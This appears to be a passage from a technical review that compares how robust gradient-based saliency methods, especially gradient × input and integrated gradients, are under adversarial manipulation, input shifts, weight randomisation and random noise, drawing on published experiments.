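Most of these experiments share a design. The researcher starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and looks for an altered copy whose explanation is as different as possible from the original's. No pixel may change by more than a small amount, so that a person sees the same picture, and the network has to keep its prediction. In an untargeted attack, any large change in the explanation will do. In a targeted attack, the new explanation has to match a map that the attacker chose in advance. (Attacks on text follow the same plan but swap words instead of shifting pixel values.)

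Finding an altered input that changes the explanation proves that the explanation is fragile at the original input, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a better search might succeed. Rankings of explanation methods are therefore hard to interpret, since the method that looks most robust may only be the one whose weak points are hardest to find.

### The first attacks

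Ghorbani and colleagues introduced attacks of this kind. They sampled 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A small classifier called SqueezeNet had labelled all 512 correctly. They compared the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, using absolute values. The baseline for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients was an average colour, not black.

One attack lowered the share of the attributions on the pixels that had originally scored highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A third, targeted attack concentrated the attributions in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it under all three methods, although no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacks never changed the predicted label and barely changed the network's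 confidence.

A control experiment shifted every pixel by a fixed amount, up or down at random, without searching for shifts that would change the explanation. For each of the three methods, a shift of 8 left on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000.

An overlap of 30% is far better than chance, because two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, which has about 50,000 pixels, would overlap by only 2%. The noise was also as strong as the limit allowed, moving every pixel by the full 8 levels. Ghorbani and colleagues add in an appendix that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly disturbed small patches. A noisy map could therefore still be used to find the highlighted part of the image, but not to rank individual pixels. The deliberate attacks, by contrast, moved the highlighted region itself.

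Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. This held for top-1,000 overlap, rank correlation and the movement of the centre of mass, and again on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. (The smaller images were harder to attack under every method, which fits the argument that fragility grows with the number of features.)

This result is evidence against the input multiplier being the main source of fragility. If it were, the plain gradient should have been more stable than integrated gradients. But the result doesn't show that the multiplier helps either. DeepLIFT has the same multiplier, and Ghorbani and colleagues name it, along with the plain gradient, as especially easy to manipulate. Integrated gradients also averages over a path, which could explain its advantage. The experiment didn't test any method both with and without the multiplier, so it can't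 separate the multiplier's effect from that of averaging.

### Steering an explanation towards a chosen picture

Dombrowski and colleagues did include gradient × input, and they attempted a harder task. They tried to give each image a specific false explanation while keeping all the network's class probabilities almost fixed, rather than just the top label. In their opening example, the heatmap of an altered photograph shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

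For the measurements they drew random pairs of ImageNet photographs. One photograph supplied the target map, and they altered the other until its explanation matched. A picture of a dog, for instance, received the explanation of a picture of a cat. They did this for 100 images per method on VGG-16, an older image classifier, with six methods:

- the plain gradient
- gradient × input
- integrated gradients
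- guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back
- a version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions through most of the network
- pattern attribution, a gradient computed with modified weights

All six explanations came to resemble their targets closely. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

Dombrowski and colleagues plot how similar each method's explanations are to the target but don't give the numbers, and they don't single out any method as resistant. Comparing the gradient with gradient × input is the most useful way to judge the effect of multiplying by the input, because they attacked both with the same settings. The attack worked on both. They used different settings for integrated gradients, so a small difference between its plot and the others could come from the settings as easily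 as from the method.

The attack on gradient × input succeeded almost entirely by changing the gradient. The target map was the cat's pixels times the cat's gradient, and the attacker had to match it using the dog's pixels, which barely changed, times a gradient the attacker could influence. If anything, multiplying by the input made the attack harder, because where a pixel's original value was zero, the product stayed near zero unless the gradient was very large.

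A user can't detect this attack by checking completeness, because the attacker can redistribute the attribution among the pixels while leaving its sum almost the same.

Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the attack on three other networks, but those comparisons used the plain gradient, so the evidence on gradient × input is narrower than the paper's overall conclusion.

### Later attacks and the ranking of methods

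Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the model*, repeated the targeted attack on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, again with VGG-16, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 8. They attacked gradient × input, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, LRP and their own method, sharing ratio decomposition. Their method passes relevance between groups of units instead of single units, and it kept the explanation closest to the original. In one example, the altered image showed a goldfish, which disappeared from every map except the one made with sharing ratio decomposition.

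Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) report what appears to be the same experiment in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, so the newer paper adds little independent evidence. Neither paper discusses how the older methods compared under attack. Their shared table gives scores for random noise, where a lower score means a more stable explanation. On VGG-16, the gradient and gradient × input both score 0.181, and integrated gradients scores 0.175.

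Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked explanations of more networks, so their results are better evidence about the effect of multiplying by the input. They found the gradient and gradient × input almost equally sensitive in most classifiers, but warn that such measurements can depend on design choices and test settings.

Integrated gradients did best in early experiments but has not done so consistently since. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over many baselines. They tested two networks trained on ImageNet, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B16. Their attack blends a faint trace of a second photograph into the input photograph. They measured the total change in the explanation as a percentage of the original explanation's total size, and compared it with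 the change caused by random noise.

The table gives results for a weak blend of 3% and a strong blend of 15%, with the same share of the second photograph's features in each case. The effect of the noise is in brackets.

| Network and blend | Gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, weak | 56% (46%) | 52% (46%) | 49% (42%) |
| ResNet-18, strong | 82% (74%) | 100% (90%) | 92% (83%) |
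| ViT-B16, weak | 58% (30%) | 49% (18%) | 89% (41%) |
| ViT-B16, strong | 119% (75%) | 116% (65%) | 169% (105%) |

On ResNet-18, the gradient changes most under the weak blend and least under the strong one. On the transformer, DeepLIFT SHAP changes most and integrated gradients least. These are the two methods with an input multiplier, so the multiplier can't explain the order.

The percentages aren't fully comparable between columns. Pesce and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient but keep the signs of the other two explanations, where an attribution that reverses its sign counts as a change of twice its size. Two maps of unrelated, normally distributed values would differ by about 141% with signs and about 83% without. The 82% for the gradient on ResNet-18 is roughly what unrelated maps would give, whereas the 100% for integrated gradients is well below the corresponding 141%.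 The strong blend may therefore have disrupted the gradient more, even though its percentage is lower.

On ResNet-18, the attack beats random noise by at most about 10 percentage points in the table, which is also less impressive than its headline result. When the attack altered only 1% of the selected features at the weak blend, noise changed integrated gradients more than the attack did (17.5% against 14.0%) and altered the images slightly less. The attack has a much clearer advantage on the transformer, and with the weak blend it changed the network's confidence by only 1 to 2 points on average. The strong blend changed confidence by 6 to 10 points on the two networks, so it only loosely meets the condition that the prediction should stay nearly the same.

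Other recent work also finds that integrated gradients is vulnerable to attack. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tests a new method on eleven convolutional and transformer networks and reports that it is up to four orders of magnitude more stable than integrated gradients. The paper attributes the instability of integrated gradients to irregular gradients, which averaging along the path only partly smooths out.

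Sarpong and Commey overstate the attacks of 2017 and 2019, citing them as showing that a tiny perturbation can change the gradient, gradient × input and Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of heatmap, by an arbitrarily large amount. Grad-CAM is not listed among the methods attacked in either experiment. The change also can't be arbitrarily large in a given ReLU network, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and so finitely many gradients. The experiments do show that attackers could change the maps beyond recognition for the images and networks they tried.

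### Whether the fault lies in the network

The main objection to these attacks, which Ghorbani and colleagues raised themselves, is that the network is fragile, while the gradient is correct at both the original and altered inputs. On this view, the attacks do not discredit the explanation method.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) turn this objection into a proposal for better tests. They argue that current tests confuse weaknesses of the attribution method with those of the network, because the tests treat two inputs as similar whenever their pixels are similar, even though the network may not. In one demonstration, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value changed the label of about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. They propose comparing explanations only between inputs that are close together and get nearly the same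 score for the predicted class.

This correction is sensible for tests that don't check the output, but it doesn't rule out the attacks above, because Ghorbani and colleagues kept only altered images with the original label, and Dombrowski and colleagues held all the class probabilities nearly constant. A model can also give similar scores for different reasons. In the linear model of the last section, the two largest contributions swapped places while the score stayed exactly the same, so a correct explanation had to change. Finally, the proposed measure averages over similar inputs, so a method could do well on it even if an attacker could produce any map they like for a few of those inputs.

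Han and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Ghorbani and colleagues, taking a successful manipulation as evidence that the explanation highlights different cues from the ones the network relies on. That follows only if the network still relied on the same cues after the alteration, which can't be determined by comparing the two maps, however different they are. One could check by covering the goldfish in the altered image and seeing whether the score falls as much as it does in the original. If it does, the map that fails to highlight the goldfish is misleading about what the network used, although it may be accurate as a derivative.

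How much the objection matters depends on what somebody wants from the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a network that labels a tissue image as malignant and a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. The doctor wants to know which tissue the network treated as evidence of cancer. She has only one image, and she probably can't examine the network herself. If an image that looks identical would have led her to biopsy a different spot, the explanation is unreliable for her purposes, even though both maps are correct derivatives of a fragile network.

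The objection has more force for an engineer who is debugging the model and wants to know how the classifier will respond to tiny changes in its input. The gradient measures this response, so if it changes sharply between neighbouring images, she learns something useful about the model. If she smoothed the map to remove those changes, she might miss the defect.

An engineer may suspect that a classifier recognises a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray instead of the disease. A single gradient-times-input map could hide the label or exaggerate it. She needs to know how the output responds to changes much larger than an infinitesimal one, so the correct derivative can mislead her in the same way as it misleads the doctor. Unlike the doctor, she can recompute the explanation on slightly altered copies of the image, cover the label and run the network again. If she knows to expect fragile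 explanations, she can deal with them with some extra computing.

### Who could carry out such an attack

Most of the attacks assume that the attacker can compute the network's gradients and alter the input before the network receives it. The attacker also needs someone to act on the explanation, since the prediction stays the same. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the attacker's goal as deceiving the person who receives the explanation. An intruder who can alter medical images could often do more direct harm by changing the diagnosis, but Ghorbani and colleagues point out that an attack that doesn't change the label may be especially hard to detect.

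The model's owner is the party most likely to meet all these conditions. For example, a lender that has to show a regulator why it rejected certain applicants has the network's weights and an obvious motive to mislead, and it may also prepare the examples that the regulator sees. The owner could also alter the model instead of the inputs. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that altered models can yield misleading explanations too. A regulator who wants to rule out doctored inputs should therefore choose the test cases herself, though this would not protect her against a doctored model.

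Pesce and colleagues say that researchers neglected earlier attacks because their requirements, including full access to the model, seemed impractical. Their new attack needs only the predictions and explanations the system returns, and it alters the image in a single step. An outsider could therefore try it against a service that shows heatmaps to its users. On ResNet-18, though, the attack often does little better than random noise.

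Keeping the weights secret also gives only limited protection. *SoK* (2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to extract private information, points out that a service that returns gradients can give an attacker nearly as much information as full access would. Gradient-times-input explanations also reveal the gradient, because a user can divide each attribution by the input value he submitted, unless that value is zero. The review notes that withholding explanations may not be enough, since attackers can sometimes build a substitute model and compute explanations from it. These studies concern copying models and exposing training data. They show that outsiders can get the information needed to attack an explanation, but do not establish whether an attack built on a substitute model would work against the original.

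The image experiments are also a poor guide to other kinds of data. A change of 8 grey levels is hard to see, so it makes sense as a limit for photographs. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, notes that researchers rarely check whether such limits carry over to tables and other structured data. A loan application might contain twenty numbers, each of which an official can check against a payslip or bank statement. Some must be whole numbers and others depend on one another, so many of the small changes an attacker could make to a photograph would be impossible or easy to notice. The attacker also has far fewer small changes to add up.

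## Tests with shifted inputs and randomised models

An explanation that changes under attack may still be correct, so the change alone doesn't prove it wrong. In some other tests, the researcher knows in advance whether the explanation should change. It should stay the same if she re-encodes the data and adjusts the network to match, but it should change if she replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers.

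### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant $m$ to every input and built a second network that cancels the shift. A first-layer unit in the original network computes $w \cdot x + b$. The second network has the same weights, but the bias becomes $b - w \cdot m$, so on the shifted input the unit computes

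$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so both networks make the same predictions and have the same gradient $g$. But gradient × input changes from $x \odot g$ to $(x+m) \odot g$. The difference, $m \odot g$, comes entirely from the multiplier.

The test used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The original network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and its input pixels ranged from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second network's inputs were shifted by −1, so they ranged from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two networks, while the maps from gradient × input and basic LRP differed between them.

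In the original encoding, a black background pixel has the value 0 and gets no attribution, while a white pixel in the digit gets its full gradient. After the shift, the white pixel has the value 0 and gets no attribution, while the black pixel gets minus its gradient. The attribution map therefore changes from containing only the digit to containing only the background, even though the picture and the predictions are the same.

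Kindermans and colleagues regard this as incorrect attribution. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the test among its metrics and treats any change as unwanted. That is slightly too harsh on gradient × input. Its all-zero reference is a black image in one encoding and a white image in the other, and both maps are reasonable if the reader knows which encoding was used. But the reader usually doesn't know, and whoever chose the encoding probably wasn't thinking about explanations.

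### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients requires the user to choose a baseline explicitly. In the MNIST test, the method failed with a baseline of zero but passed with a black image. The value for black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data, so the difference $x - x'$ between the input and the black baseline stayed the same.

Kindermans and colleagues then found a shift that made integrated gradients fail with the black baseline as well. They added a picture of a checkered box to every image and corrected the biases as before. The box appeared in the maps from gradient × input and from integrated gradients with either baseline.

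This result depends on how they defined black. Their baseline was a uniform image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, but after this shift an encoded black image is no longer uniform because it also contains the box. If the baseline had been $x' + m$, the difference from the input and the gradients along the path would have been the same as before, and so would the attributions. Integrated gradients therefore passes the test for any constant shift if the user shifts the baseline by the same amount as the data.

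In one example, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. To get a chosen map $\hat s$ for one image, they set the shift to $m = \hat s / g - x$, dividing pixel by pixel, so that $(x + m) \odot g = \hat s$. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, and the cat still appeared in the explanations from gradient × input, basic LRP and integrated gradients with both baselines.

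In practice, only the model's owner could do this, because it requires control of both the preprocessing and the network's biases. A cat in a digit is easy to notice, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar manipulation would be much harder to spot in audio or text. An auditor who uses integrated gradients can guard against it by choosing a baseline in the raw data and running it through the owner's preprocessing. The planted pattern then appears in both the input and the baseline, so it cancels out.

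One reply to the shift test is to normalise the data. Subtracting each feature's average cancels any constant shift, because the average moves by the same amount. Kindermans and colleagues accept that this would solve the problem for many of the methods in their experiments, but they don't consider it a general solution because other transformations could still distort the attributions. Normalising also implicitly makes the average input the baseline, because that input is now zero. This is quite sensible for a loan application, where the attributions then describe how the applicant differs from a typical one. For photographs, the average is a greyish blur, and any pixel that matches it gets no attribution.

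Pattern attribution, which derives its reference from the covariance between inputs and outputs in the data, passed every shift test. In a linear model, however, it divides the output among the features in the same proportions for every input. For the input $(0, 0, 100)$, the first two features would get the same shares as for any other input, although their values are zero. The method therefore passes these tests partly because it ignores how much of each feature the input contains.

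SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations for many noisy copies of an input, failed the test whenever the underlying method did.

### Changing a feature's unit

Judging by the shift test alone, a user should drop the multiplier. But the plain gradient fails a closely related test. Suppose that somebody records feature $i$ in a different unit, so that its value becomes $c\,x_i$, and divides the weights on that feature by $c$ to compensate. The predictions stay the same, but the derivative becomes $g_i / c$. Gradient × input doesn't change:

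$$(c\,x_i)\cdot\frac{g_i}{c} = x_i\,g_i$$

Both effects appear in a small weather model that estimates evaporation from a reservoir as twice the temperature in °C plus five times the wind speed in metres per second. Suppose it is 20 °C with a wind of 10 m/s. Each pair below gives the attribution of temperature, then wind. The last column multiplies the gradient by the difference from a baseline of 15 °C and still air. For a linear model, this is the same as integrated gradients.

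| Units | Gradient | Gradient × input | Gradient × difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| °C and m/s | (2, 5) | (40, 50) | (10, 50) |
| kelvin and m/s | (2, 5) | (586.3, 50) | (10, 50) |
| °C and km/h | (2, 1.39) | (40, 50) | (10, 50) |
| °F and m/s | (1.11, 5) | (75.6, 50) | (10, 50) |

Converting temperature to kelvin shifts the input and makes temperature the top feature under gradient × input. Temperature also becomes the top feature under the plain gradient when wind speed is rescaled to km/h. Converting temperature to Fahrenheit both shifts and rescales it. Only the last column stays the same throughout, because the baseline is converted along with the data.

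The effect of changing units depends on the data. The pixels of a photograph usually share one scale, so changing it multiplies every gradient by the same constant and the heatmap looks the same. In a credit model, recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies the gradient for income by 1,000 but leaves the gradient for age unchanged. Comparing plain gradients across such features is almost meaningless unless the features are on a common scale. Multiplying each gradient by its input is therefore useful for tables of mixed data, because it cancels the effect of the unit. Multiplying by the difference from a well-chosen baseline instead keeps this benefit and doesn't depend on where each scale has its zero.

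### Replacing the weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known test with randomised models. The test replaces the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, step by step from the output towards the input, and recomputes the explanation after each step. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should soon look completely different.

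The plain gradient's maps changed. In the gradient × input and integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after many of the steps. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed, even though it doesn't multiply by the input, so a method can fail without that multiplication.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. When the researchers explained the networks' predictions with gradient × input or integrated gradients, the digit was still clearly visible in the maps. They warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

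The measured change in a map depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of its values. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation stayed high with absolute values, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Why the outline survives

Randomising a model's weights scrambles the gradient, but the gradient is still multiplied by the same input image, so that image appears in the maps from both before and after randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues checked this without a network by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the two products looked much alike.

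Sundararajan and Taly replied to an early version of these results in *A Note About* (2018), and worked out how much of the similarity on MNIST came from how Adebayo and colleagues measured it. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives them exactly zero, whatever the weights are. Those ties raise the rank correlation. If 80% of the entries are zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the Spearman correlation is about 0.98.

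With the black pixels left out, the correlation dropped to around 0.4 after the output layer was randomised, and stayed there. Multiplying the images by random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity was about what multiplying by the image produces by itself. This similarity disappeared when the signs were kept.

Sundararajan and Taly conclude that the absolute values and the black pixels caused the problem, rather than integrated gradients. This is fair if we consider only the numbers. The sum of the attributions also fell towards zero as the network lost its confidence in the label, so a user who looked at the total would notice something was wrong. But most people look at a heatmap, which often shows absolute values and is usually rescaled so that its brightest pixel is as bright as possible. They agree that visualisation needs more work, and say they haven't shown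 the methods to be trustworthy.

Seeing a bird in a gradient × input map is no evidence that the network used the bird, because a network with random weights can produce one too. The signs and relative brightness of different parts of the bird do depend on the network. Kokhlikyan and colleagues confirmed the input multiplier's role by removing it from integrated gradients, after which the maps of a randomised image classifier looked random. In a text classifier, randomising the weights changed the maps with or without the multiplier. Each word enters that classifier as a long list of numbers, and adding up their attributions lets positive and negative values cancel, so the maps keep little of the input's structure.

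### What critics say about the randomisation test

Most criticism of the test concerns its later use by other researchers to rank explanation methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that these rankings disagreed with those from occlusion tests, which blur the patches with the highest attributions and measure how far the prediction drops. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better on occlusion than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does badly on the weight-randomisation test.

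They attribute part of the gap to noise. Similarity between maps is usually measured with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is close to its minimum when two maps are uncorrelated. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may account for some of the plain gradient's good result.

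The rest of the gap comes from what randomisation leaves in place. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful explanation should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. By a theorem in the paper, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group overtakes a positive contribution from the stronger one in at most about 3% of random draws. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the output.

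These arguments do little to defend gradient × input. The argument about lower layers doesn't cover a network whose weights are all random, where multiplying by the input still makes the image appear in the map. Binder and colleagues object to treating a bigger change as a sign of a better explanation, but they accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the explanation depends on the weights.

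Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a random network may well respond mainly to the digit, and a correct explanation would then highlight it both before and after training. They built tasks where training should change which part of the image the network responds to. One task placed a photograph of an espresso next to one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted just the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both pictures. They didn't test any method with an input multiplier. Gradient × input would probably have passed as well, because the product is close to zero wherever the trained network's gradient is.

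Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. The gradient-based methods then did worse, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. Another version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes, instead of comparing it with the old one. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the original result. Random attributions should rank last, but they didn't always. Every method changed to some degree when the weights did, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version.

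Researchers still use the test, mostly as a minimum requirement. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to a new method that learns which pixels suffice for a prediction. The maps from trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4%. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. One of its methods, a variant of LRP, ranked the pixels almost identically after the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 were randomised, with a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends random networks as a statistical control for interpretability research in general, but calls ruling out the artefacts they expose a low bar.

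### A version of gradient × input that passes

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, examined gradient × input maps for every possible label, not just the one the network chose. For a picture of a 3, the digit was also plainly visible in the maps for 5 and 7. A pixel that supports several labels about equally doesn't explain why the network preferred one of them.

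Their method, competitive gradient × input, computes the product of gradient and input for every label. At each pixel, it keeps the predicted label's score if that score is positive and the highest across all labels, or negative and the lowest. It sets all other pixels to zero.

When Gupta and Arora randomised any single layer of VGG-19, the competitive map of a bird went almost blank, while ordinary gradient × input still showed the bird. The competitive version also removed the digit from the map of a network trained on shuffled labels. They attribute the blank maps to chance. The competitive map keeps a pixel only if the predicted label has the highest or lowest score there, which rarely happens when the scores for $k$ labels are unrelated random numbers. Gupta and Arora put the probability at $1/k$, but it is closer to $2/k$ because either extreme counts. That leaves 0.2% of the pixels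 with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and about 20% with ten digits. In a trained network, the predicted label's total score is typically two to four times the others', so enough pixels remain for a usable map.

The competition doesn't remove the input multiplier, though. At any one pixel, the scores for all the labels contain the same factor $x_i$, so which label wins depends only on the gradients (unless $x_i$ is zero, when every score is zero). The surviving pixels still get the score $x_i\,g_i$. Competitive gradient × input therefore passes the randomisation test but fails the constant-shift test, as the original does. It also needs one gradient per label instead of one in total.

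Gupta and Arora didn't measure stability under noise, but there is some reason to expect their method to be less stable than the ordinary gradient-times-input product, which has no threshold for setting a pixel to zero. When two labels have nearly equal scores at a pixel, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order, and the pixel's attribution then jumps to or from zero.

### Misleading and unstable explanations

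The constant-shift test gives the clearest case against multiplying the gradient by the input. It shows that the gradient × input map depends on which colour is encoded as zero, which is a different defect from instability. A deployed system uses one encoding, so it produces the same map for a given image every time, and the shift is unrelated to noise in the image. Even a steady map can mislead a reader who thinks the contributions are relative to black when they are relative to white.

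The randomisation test detects maps that change too little when the model is randomised. A stability measurement can't detect this defect and may even give a better score to methods that have it. A method that returned the input image would be very stable under noise, but its explanations would contain nothing about the network. Somebody who selects a method by stability alone may therefore choose one that mostly copies the image.

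The encoding can also distort a measurement of stability. Noise changes gradient × input mainly through the gradient term, which is the change in the gradient multiplied by the input, so it is zero wherever a pixel's value is zero. For a digit whose pixels are 80% black and 20% white, if noise changes the gradient by similar amounts everywhere, the gradient term is about 0.45 times as long as the change in the gradient when black is 0 and white is 1, and about 0.89 times as long when black is −1 and white is 0. Without rescaling, max-sensitivity would be roughly twice as high with the second encoding for the same network, image and noise.

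## Measurements under random noise, with and without the multiplier

Researchers measure how much explanations change under random noise by perturbing an input several times and recomputing the explanation each time. Most of these tests compare different methods, but a few include the same method with and without the input multiplier.

### Seven methods on handwritten digits

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared seven methods on a classifier of MNIST digits. Four of them were the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and basic LRP. The other three need only the network's outputs:

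- Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes.
- LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input.
- SHAP estimates how much the output changes on average when a feature joins different subsets of the other features.

Adding normally distributed noise to a digit barely changed the classifier's confidence but changed the explanations considerably. LIME and occlusion explanations were among those that changed the most.

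They then computed the local Lipschitz estimate for 100 digits, searching for the worst nearby input instead of sampling at random. This makes the test closer to a weak attack than to random noise. The search tried up to 200 inputs per digit, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. All seven methods were significantly affected. LIME was affected most, even though its shorter search should, if anything, have made it look more stable.

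Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's result to its use of whole patches of the image as features. LIME also draws new altered copies every time it runs, so two runs on the same input give different explanations, as Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*

Gradient-based methods were generally more stable than the others in these experiments, so there was no sign that gradient × input is unusually fragile. But the results don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola plot the estimates without giving averages, and the estimates depend on the scale of the attributions, which differs between methods. They also found that barely altering a photograph of a bull mastiff changed the plain gradient's map considerably, while the classifier's confidence only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The plain gradient has no multiplier,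 so something else must have caused that change in the map.

### Integrated gradients with and without the multiplier

The most direct evidence comes from Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who measured the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients with and without the multiplier. They used Inception, an image classifier, and BERT, an older language model they had trained further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They averaged the results over ten inputs.

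| Model | With the multiplier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.289 | 0.262 |
| BERT | 0.330 | 0.035 |

On the image model, the multiplier raised max-sensitivity by 10%. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the measurement at nine stages of replacing the network's weights with random numbers, and max-sensitivity was 2% to 14% higher with the multiplier at every stage. The split into a gradient term and a multiplier term predicts roughly this small, consistent effect for pixels, whose values are usually much larger than the noise. Han and colleagues' noise scores for VGG-16 also fit this prediction, since they were the same for the gradient and gradient × input.

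After the weights were randomised, structural similarity to the original map was almost twice as high with the multiplier as without it. So on images, multiplying by the input made the explanation slightly more sensitive to noise and much less sensitive to what the network had learned.

On BERT, the multiplier raised max-sensitivity almost tenfold, probably because BERT's inputs are small. BERT represents each word as 768 numbers, typically only about 0.05 in size. The test's noise of up to 0.02 per number has a root-mean-square size of about 0.012. If Kokhlikyan and colleagues added it to the raw word vectors, the multiplier term alone would change the explanation by roughly a quarter, which is not far from the measured 0.33. The same noise would change a mid-grey pixel by about 2%.

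The effect on BERT therefore looks real, but its practical importance is doubtful, because nothing in ordinary use adds a little noise to every number in a word vector. A typing error, for example, replaces one word vector with a completely different one. The test also doesn't show whether the multiplier would matter as much for larger changes, when the gradient might change a lot.

The BERT figures are also hard to reconcile. For one sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", the appendix reports the opposite pattern: max-sensitivity is 0.555 with the multiplier and 0.811 without it. If this sentence had been one of the ten and the calculation had been the same, it alone would have raised the average without the multiplier to at least 0.081, but the reported average is 0.035. So either the sentence wasn't among the ten or the calculations differed, and a reader can't tell which figure better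 describes the maps that people look at.

In the same table, the sentence's total attribution is 4.3 with the multiplier and 0.0000002 without it. This is probably because BERT takes the 768 numbers in each word's vector and subtracts their average before using them. Adding the same amount to all 768 numbers would then not change the output, so their gradients would sum to zero, leaving only rounding error in each word's total. A user who drops the multiplier from a text explanation would have to combine the 768 gradients in some other way, such as by taking the length of the gradient vector.

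Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, how badly an explanation predicts the change in output when the input changes. They perturbed the input by small random amounts for the version without the multiplier, but by the whole difference between input and baseline for the version with it, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

The experiment is small, with ten inputs and five perturbations of each. Still, the image results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the multiplier is the main source of instability, because about nine tenths of the max-sensitivity remained without it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing explanations with and without the multiplier and comparing them.

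### Instability relative to the input and to the output

Tests on tabular data cover many more cases but use different measures. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz estimate depends on the scale of the attributions and ignores what happens inside the model. In a small network they tested, some perturbed inputs kept their label even though their internal representations looked more like those of the other class.

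They propose measuring the percentage change in the explanation, and dividing it by the change in the input, in the internal representation or in the output. The benchmark described by Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, writes the input and output versions as

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\,/\,\|\phi(x)\|}{\|x-x'\|\,/\,\|x\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x'}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\,/\,\|\phi(x)\|}{\|f(x)-f(x')\|\,/\,\|f(x)\|}$$

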